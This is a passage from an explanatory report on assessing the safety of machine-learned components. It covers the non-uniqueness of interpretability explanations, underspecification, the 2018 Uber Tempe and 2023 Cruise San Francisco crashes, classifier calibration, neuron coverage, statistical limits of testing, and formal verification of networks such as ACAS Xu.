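Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out, and where in the network. If it succeeded, an assessor might treat the recovered algorithm as a substitute for the missing program text. But unlike a program, which has one text, a network may have several incompatible explanations that fit its behaviour. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics.

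*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of a network with two internal nodes, A and B. Each node copies an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals the input. A common way to test an explanation is to remove every part of the network that it leaves out and check whether the output stays correct. The explanation that A carries the signal passes this test, and so does the explanation that B carries it. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation does not help. However, if the complete network is kept and only one node is changed at a time, the output stays correct when A is forced to 0 and when B is forced to 0, which fits only an explanation that includes both nodes.

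Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accepts either.

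Researchers looked for explanations of how one network with six hidden neurons computed XOR. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and swapped activations between runs to find groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match their steps to neurons. In all, the network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

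Many of the 45,000 explanations share an algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. By their count, only 56 formulas of the permitted depth compute XOR. Still, when they repeated the experiment with other logic gates and random starting weights, they never found a network with exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

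Findings from networks trained on logic gates may not apply to useful networks. Méloux and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers alone. Later papers looked at language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and attributes this to superposition. A large network has so many possible sets of connections that some of them add up to almost the same result, which is enough to produce the same decision when the decision is not close.

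Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how often separate small groups of neurons can each change a language model's answer in the same way. Three models of one to two billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their activations from the first step alone usually made a model switch to that step's answer, in this example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where overwriting the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This was less common when the model's confidence in its original answer was high, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after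 seeing some of the results.

Other researchers dispute how much these differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) confirms that multiple circuits exist in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters but finds that structurally different ones carry out the same function, so the explanations might differ only in where they locate a single mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines what happens when a developer files such an explanation as evidence, tested its own circuits for this and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The two results concern different circuits, and neither settles the question for networks in general.

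Whether a network's internal state can be read also depends on which rules for decoding its activations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any decoding rule, however complicated. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear rules, which assumes that networks encode information linearly.

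Méloux and colleagues accept that an engineer who only wants to predict or adjust a network's behaviour may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. An assessor searching for unintended behaviour needs more. In the example with nodes A and B, someone who accepted "A carries the signal" as the whole explanation would not expect the output to be 1 for every input if a fault fixed B at 1.

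### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A developer who trains the same kind of network repeatedly also gets different internal mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100 per cent accurate. In ten networks, the smallest group of units that reliably carried the running answer had two units; in nineteen it had three, and in one it had four. A developer therefore cannot determine from accuracy alone which mechanism a particular network contains, although the result does not imply that the networks would ever give different answers.

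Internal differences between trained networks become a safety problem when they lead to different behaviour on inputs outside the test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the cause underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and accuracy target do not determine a single model, so training can produce several that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use.

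Suppose every vehicle in a collection of runway images has a flashing beacon. One network trained on these images might learn to detect the shape of a vehicle, and another the beacon. Both could get the same score on test images from the same collection, and the difference would appear only when a truck with a broken beacon drove onto the runway. Two programmers working from the same requirement also write different programs, but a reviewer can read the code to see which condition each program checks.

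Cheng and colleagues found a related effect in networks that suggest manoeuvres for a car on a motorway. They first confirmed that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre, moving left when another vehicle was already there. They then trained several networks on this data and calculated the highest leftward speed each could suggest in that situation. The maximum was 0.69 and 0.47 metres per second for networks with 10 and 20 neurons per layer, and 2.11, 1.96 and 1.73 for those with 25, 40 and 50. To the researchers' surprise, not all of the networks met the safety requirement, so safe training data did not guarantee a safe network. The result is not a pure case of underspecification, because the networks differed in size and the paper does not report whether they were equally accurate.

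### Small networks with well-defined inputs

Most of these difficulties shrink when a network is small and has only a few inputs, each with a definite meaning. In the example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, one short argument covered every input. An experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, is a practical network that researchers often study. According to Redman and colleagues, it has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. The inputs are quantities such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so an engineer can state a requirement in terms of them, and software can prove whether the network meets it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of such exact proofs at a few thousand neurons.

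However, making a network small does not give its neurons meanings. The XOR network had only six hidden neurons and still allowed more than 45,000 explanations. It is easy to assess because its two inputs have only four combinations of 0 and 1, so anyone can check its answer to each without knowing how it works.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a more useful network of this kind, which Collins Aerospace developed to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. This compact network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. For any set of inputs, engineers can in principle run the original algorithm and compare the two answers. They can't check a network that looks for obstacles on a runway this way, because its inputs are the brightness values of thousands or millions of pixels and no formula gives the correct answer for every possible image.

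## What goes wrong when a learned system misreads its surroundings?

A self-driving car has to act on an estimate of its surroundings, such as "bicycle in the left lane, moving north", and the software that plans the car's path may have no other information about the bicycle. There are detailed public records of two crashes in American cities, in 2018 and 2023, in which such estimates were wrong. In both cases, rules and arrangements made by people made the consequences of the wrong estimate much worse.

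### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

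Uber's software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label usually determined the object's goal, such as continuing along its lane for a vehicle. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the positions where it had already detected the object, but it stopped using those earlier positions whenever the label changed. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

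The table shows what the software made of the woman and her bicycle.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
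| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The lost history mattered because calculating a speed takes at least two timed positions. Two positions can show, for example, that a person six metres from a car's path is walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second and will reach it in four seconds. After most changes of label, Uber's software had only the latest position and treated the object as stationary. At 3.9 seconds the label had stayed the same long enough to provide some history, but the software predicted that the "vehicle" would follow the left lane, when the woman was walking across it.

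The system never labeled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalking. Classifiers of this kind normally learn from examples, so the wrong labels may well be a learned component's error. The rule about tracking history and the omission of jaywalkers were ordinary design faults, which an engineer could have found by reviewing the requirements, without looking inside any network.

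The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking only gradually. At about 20 metres a second (45 mph), a car with these limits needs roughly 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software had first detected the woman 3.5 seconds before that point, but it did not classify the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to suppress braking for the next second while it rechecked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

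When the second ended, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented this, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Both companies had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

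The operator, who was the last safeguard, spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The pedestrian's actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no formal safety plan.

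Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. After the crash, the company changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. The new version also braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that this version would have identified the woman correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. That is the company's own claim about a crash it already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different crash.

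### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car struck her, ran over her and stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, drew harsher conclusions from the same record.

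In the first part of the sequence, a learned model correctly predicted that the woman crossing the Cruise car's lane would be gone by the time the car arrived, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing. Koopman points out that California's road rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's own path, but did not check whether the two might collide with each other.

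After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise software tracked her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The software braked because it had detected something in the car's path, but it gave the command only 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

Exponent's account of whether the car could have avoided her seems inconsistent. According to its detailed calculation, a braking command would have prevented contact if given up to 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had just landed in the lane. But its summary says that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which happened 2.9 seconds before impact. Koopman relies on the calculation and concludes that the car had time to stop. Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her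 too, since people take more than a second to react.

The second movement has a clearer explanation. After a collision, a separate subsystem chose between stopping at once and pulling over, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from the object's last position in the tracking software. By then, the car's body was hiding most of the woman from the lidar sensors, and only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, remained in view. The recorded track put her beside the car, so the subsystem registered a side collision, for which the prescribed response was to pull over.

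The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat its position as a stopping place. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because the trapped woman's legs made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a loss of driving ability. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

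Exponent found that the intermittent labels did not contribute to this second movement. When choosing a response, the subsystem treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it did not need the right label. Uber's path prediction had lacked this kind of sensible rule. But the subsystem still relied on correct positions, and it had no rule for a person who had just disappeared from the tracking data next to the car. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without permission from Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it only when it was already pulling over.

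Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a search for broken parts or programming errors would not have prevented the crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driving systems and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rate, that distance would produce between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions on average, so a company could easily drive that far without seeing one.

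Cruise said that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, quoted Cruise's statement in a document on its investigation.

The company also failed to be transparent with regulators. By the morning after the crash, its leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. They met regulators that day and played, or tried to play, the car's video of the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections disrupted several of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. The law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that the company intended to mislead regulators, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards them.

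In a more recent case, a Waymo driverless car struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal regulators opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January 2026, and as of September 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the probable cause. It is too early to call the collision a perception error, since a car can hit someone its software has identified correctly.

### Labels, scores and calibration

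The last step of a typical classifier makes the changing labels in Tempe easier to understand. The network gives each label a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives an object raw scores of 2.0 for "vehicle", 1.8 for "bicycle" and 0.5 for "pedestrian". Softmax turns these into 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. Planning software that receives only the top label gets "vehicle". In the next image, the object might have turned slightly, swapping the first two scores and changing the label to "bicycle". The network's output has barely changed, but a program that restarts tracking at each new label loses all its data on the object's movement.

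Softmax also divides all of the probability among the available labels, even when none of them fits. If all three raw scores were lower by 10, which might happen with an object unlike anything in the training data, softmax would still produce 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, because only the differences between the scores matter. A fourth label, "other", can cover such objects if the training examples teach the classifier when to use it. Uber's software had this label but treated every "other" object as stationary, which was dangerous when the object was moving. Developers can also add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

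A score of 0.49 can be read as a 49 per cent chance that the object is a vehicle only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 detections "pedestrian" with a score of 0.9. It is calibrated at that score if about 900 of them are pedestrians, and overconfident if only 700 are. Training does not guarantee calibration, so developers have to measure it on examples they did not use for training.

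A common correction is to divide all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 in the example above changes the probabilities to 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20. This lowers the classifier's confidence, but "vehicle" still comes first, and the label will still change when the first two scores swap order.

Good calibration can also hide a dangerous weakness, because it is measured as an average. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 detections are of people walking normally and 100 are of shapes that resemble someone pushing a bicycle. If the label is right for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, it is right 900 times in all, which matches the score of 0.9 even though the label is wrong for more than half of the second group. To find this weakness, an assessor would have to know which groups to examine separately. The calibration result also holds only for conditions like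 those in which the developer measured it.

Repeated images do not solve the problem either. Successive images show the same person in nearly the same pose, light and place, so the same mistake tends to recur. If misses were independent, a classifier that missed a pedestrian in one image out of ten would miss the same person ten times in a row only once in ten billion attempts. In Tempe the labels changed repeatedly for more than four seconds, and none of them was "pedestrian".

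Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, recommend passing the uncertainty on to the rest of the system. For automatic emergency braking, the software would attach a confidence level to each object's position, movement and label, and to whether the object exists. The planner could then slow down for something that might be a pedestrian. But the confidence levels must still be right in the situations that matter, and a planner that brakes for every faint possibility would produce the false alarms that Uber was trying to avoid.

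### Explicit models and end-to-end networks

Uber and Cruise each used an explicit model of the surroundings, a list of objects with labels, positions and predicted paths. Rueß and Burton call this kind of model a context model, which perception software builds and planning software uses. Its entries have agreed meanings, so engineers can state requirements about them.

Let S be the set of situations that engineers know to be safe. Rueß and Burton express the requirement for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking in any situation in S must lead to a situation that is also in S. Engineers may be able to prove this for a braking program, but the proof holds only if the learned system has described the situation correctly. If the system places a woman in the next lane when she is about to step in front of the car, the proof applies to the situation it described and not to the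 real one.

*Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides the safety argument into two claims, that the system's model of its surroundings matches the world and that the system's actions are safe if it does. Conventional software can usually guard the actions, so most of the difficulty lies in the first claim. The paper proposes using the model to predict what the sensors should detect next. If the prediction is nearly right, the software slightly corrects the model. If the error is large, either the sensors or their interpretation has failed or something unexpected has happened in the world, and the software must work out which.

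In Tempe, such a check would have found repeated errors, because the software kept predicting that an object would stay where it was and the object kept turning up closer to the car's lane. In San Francisco, a model that predicted the continued presence of people nearby would have registered a large error when a pedestrian vanished beside the car. However, if the perception software never detects an object, the model will not predict it either, so both will show a clear road and the check will find no error.

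The end-to-end networks that Salay and colleagues advised against may contain no explicit model of the surroundings. Rueß and Burton mention an experimental car by the chip maker Nvidia as an exception to the usual separation of perception and planning. The term "end-to-end" can mislead, because Exponent also uses it for Cruise's prediction model, which predicted the paths of objects that other software had already identified. Cruise's car therefore still had an explicit model of its surroundings.

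The Tempe crash is an argument for the end-to-end approach. The failure arose partly at a boundary that people had designed, where the software reduced sensor data to one of four labels and then deleted the history. A single network has no such boundary and could learn to respond to a shape moving towards the road without having to label it. But it would not have produced the labels and predicted paths that investigators compiled into a table. They would have had only the sensor data, the car's movements and activations with no agreed meanings. An assessor examining the network before the crash also could not have told whether a safe manoeuvre came from a correct estimate or from luck.

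Developers have moved towards combining learned representations with explicit ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) described a system whose parts exchange learned numerical representations but which also produces explicit objects and road features that other software can check. As evidence of safety, Waymo cited more than 100 million driverless miles and over 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. These figures cover the whole service, including its maps, remote staff and choice of roads, so they cannot show how much the explicit model contributes.

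Tesla prefers a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued in October 2025 that hand-designed boundaries between perception and planning lose information, and that the network can still produce readable outputs such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. He supported this with driving examples and demonstrations. Such outputs would help an investigator, but an assessor would need separate evidence that the driving commands depend on them, because the network could display a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if the road were empty.

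## Can testing and mathematical proof replace an understanding of the network?

An assessor who cannot interpret a network's internal state can still judge its behaviour by testing it on many inputs, or by trying to prove that its outputs obey a rule for every input in some range. Engineers use both methods on ordinary software, but they also read the code. For a learned component, tests and proofs would have to replace most of that reading.

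### Neuron coverage

Testers use structural coverage to find the parts of a program they have not yet run. They learn almost nothing from it about a neural network, because every input passes through nearly the whole calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can produce 100 per cent coverage.

Researchers proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the proportion of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron usually counts as activated if its value exceeds zero or another threshold. In the small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, the inputs 2 and 0 give the four hidden nodes the values 2, 2, 8 and 2, so this one test achieves full neuron coverage. The first label scores 8 and the second −18, so the network chooses the first by a wide margin. But the inputs −1 and 0 set all four nodes to zero, and the two labels get equal scores. A tester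 who relied on the coverage figure would have no reason to look for that case.

High neuron coverage is not much harder to reach in larger networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100 per cent neuron coverage. It also reports that testers could still find unusual behaviour even at 100 per cent coverage.

Stricter criteria require many more tests. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC, the criterion for the most critical aviation software, so that tests must show that switching one neuron on or off can by itself switch a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares other criteria, which divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach. But a test that reaches a new section may reveal nothing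 useful, because the sections, unlike the branches of a program, do not separate situations that a programmer chose to treat differently.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked whether higher coverage produces better tests. They modified attack algorithms, which search for small changes to an input that make a network fail, to favour changes that activate more neurons. Higher coverage made the tests worse, as they detected fewer defects, used less natural inputs and favoured some output labels over others. Earlier studies had credited high coverage with finding faults, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues, based on a preliminary experiment, that the search for adversarial inputs was more likely responsible.

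### Three divided by n

Testers can also ignore a system's structure and count its failures. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and failures in different hours are independent. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). If testers see no failures in n hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ above which such a run would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

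FAA guidance sets approximate limits on how often an aircraft system may fail, depending on the consequences. The table shows how much failure-free testing it would take to show that a system meets each limit.

| Consequence of failure | Limit per flight hour | Hours without failure | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
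| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 |

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day would take about a century to accumulate three billion hours. If one failure occurred during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers retrained the network to correct the fault, they would have a new system and would have to restart the count.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 about all life-critical software. They also considered ways to shorten the test. Developers can extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they remove faults, but at such low rates this also takes far too long. Another idea is to run two separately developed programs, either of which can keep the aircraft safe. If one failed once in 10,000 hours and the other once in 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the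 same hour once in a billion hours. Testers could demonstrate the first rate in about 3 years and the second in about 34. But they would also have to show that the failures were independent, and in experiments, separately written versions of a program had failed on the same inputs.

Two neural networks are unlikely to do better, particularly if they learned from similar data. Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that a hard input is likely to make both channels of such a system fail. A pedestrian half hidden in mist, for example, is hard for any network that relies on a camera. None of the 83 papers that Zhang and Li reviewed focused on defence against common-cause failures.

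The 3/n bound also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues expect the assumption that successive inputs are independent to matter little when failures are rare, though they want more research on this. They regard changes in operating conditions as a major problem for every argument based on field experience. For example, a test in Arizona gives little information about driving in snow, however long it runs.

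Simulation can make testing faster, but its results describe only the simulated world. If 10,000 copies of a simulator each ran at 100 times normal speed, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. To apply the result to the real world, the developers would need to know that the simulator omits nothing that could cause a failure even once in a billion hours, which is as difficult to show as the original claim.

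### What earlier evidence adds

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also in 1993, used Bayesian statistics, in which an engineer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the engineer at first treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after n hours without failure the probability of surviving another t hours is n/(n + t). A system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next year. Engineers can be confident of a failure rate of one in a billion after a feasible test only if they were nearly as confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence could justify such a strong initial belief.

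Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference as a way to use evidence from a network's development without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires an engineer to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. This method needs only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the network fails on no more than one input in 100,000. The engineer then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this belief.

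Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 inputs. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above one in 10,000. The initial odds that the network meets the requirement are 9 to 1. After n inputs without a failure, they are

9 × e^(−0.00001n) / e^(−0.0001n) = 9 × e^(0.00009n).

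The odds reach 99 to 1 after about 27,000 inputs. A conventional test that ignores prior belief needs about 46,000 for 99 per cent confidence, so the earlier evidence reduces the testing by about 40 per cent. If the engineer had started with only 50 per cent confidence, the same calculation would give about 51,000 inputs, more than the conventional test needs.

For some systems, this much testing is feasible. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant acts only when something triggers a demand for it, and the threshold for SIL 4, the strictest industrial level, is one failure in 10,000 demands. A tester could plausibly arrange tens of thousands of realistic demands. But a network that processes ten camera images a second and fails on one in 10,000 makes a mistake about every 17 minutes. If the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, the calculation in the example still gives 2.7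 billion hours of testing. After any feasible test, the engineers would have little more than the 90 per cent confidence they started with, and an assessor would have to ask what justified that confidence.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's error rate on inputs it has not seen. Zhao and colleagues define the error rate as the total probability, in actual use, of the inputs the network gets wrong. Better training can reduce most of this error, but it cannot remove the part that comes from ambiguous inputs, such as images that different people label differently.

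The simplest way to bound a network's error rate is to test it on images that played no part in training. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is no more than 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. If the network makes no errors on those images, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03 per cent for the true error rate.

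Statisticians can also calculate bounds from the training data. These must allow for the fact that training selected one network, out of a huge number of possible ones, because it did well on exactly those examples. With 95 per cent confidence, a basic version is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + 3) / 2m),

where N is the number of networks that training could have produced and m is the number of training examples. A network with 13,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2⁴¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With a million training examples, the formula allows the true error to be 38 percentage points above the training error. For a network with a million weights, the margin is over 300 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds for particular kinds of network, but these too normally assume that the inputs in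 use come from the same source as the training examples.

EASA nevertheless asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds in its guidance for machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically support these bounds with extensive tests on varied data and theoretical analysis. The European research project MLEAP has investigated practical ways to demonstrate such bounds and whether the available verification tools are feasible to use. Based on the arithmetic above, most of the evidence will probably have to come from tests, so the limits on statistical testing still apply.

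### Proving a rule for every input

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing can't do because each test covers only one. Formal methods, which include proving that a program meets a precise specification, are established in safety engineering. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends them at high integrity levels.

To prove that a network behaves as required, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a rule that the output must obey for every input in that region. Verification software then looks for a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that breaks the rule. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a method sound if every property it reports as proved is true. A complete method also never returns "unknown".

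Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden nodes that both calculate ReLU(x), the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the difference between them:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

A person can see that y is always 0. Suppose the software has to prove that y stays between −0.1 and 0.1 for every x from −1 to 1. The fastest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each node. Each hidden node lies between 0 and 1, so the method calculates that their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but much too wide to prove the rule, because the method does not account for both nodes depending on the same x.

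Most modern tools enclose each node between two straight lines instead. For x from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) never lies above the line (x + 1)/2 or below the line x/2. These lines are ½ apart at every x, so y must lie between −½ and ½. This range is half as wide as before, but still too wide to prove the rule.

The software can finish the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, both nodes equal x and y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both nodes equal 0 and y = 0 − 0 = 0. The network is linear within each case, so the result is exact.

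The disadvantage is that the number of cases can double with every node that could be either on or off within the region, so 300 such nodes could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many nodes stay on or stay off throughout a small region and need no splitting. The best tools calculate quick bounds first and split only the parts of the problem that the bounds leave undecided, a procedure called branch and bound. This often works well, but nobody can guarantee that it will finish in a reasonable time.

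### The ACAS Xu proofs

Researchers developed many of these methods on the experimental networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for much aircraft equipment. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the drone's own speed. It gives a score to each of five options, which are no turn and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

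Engineers wrote requirements in terms of the network's inputs. For example, if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that no turn is needed. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a method that postpones splitting nodes for as long as possible, and used it to check ten such properties. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

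Some of those checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition still uses the same 45 networks. It checks four of the properties on every network and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per case, often in a few seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

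These 47 failures show that the proofs are useful even for networks that approximate a carefully designed table. On some inputs, the networks' outputs violated rules that their designers had written down, and engineers can find such faults without knowing what any neuron means.

However, each property concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a sequence in which the drone turns, the inputs change and the system gives new advice, perhaps from another of the 45 networks. Researchers therefore began to analyse the closed loop, which consists of the networks and a model of how both aircraft move. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran did this under the favourable assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed all advice immediately and the other aircraft flew straight. They still found situations in which the networks guided the drone into a collision. Engineers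 have proposed pairing the networks with a conventional backup.

### What current tools can prove

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later there were 11 teams and 24 sets containing 3,373 cases. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

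| Network | Cases | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
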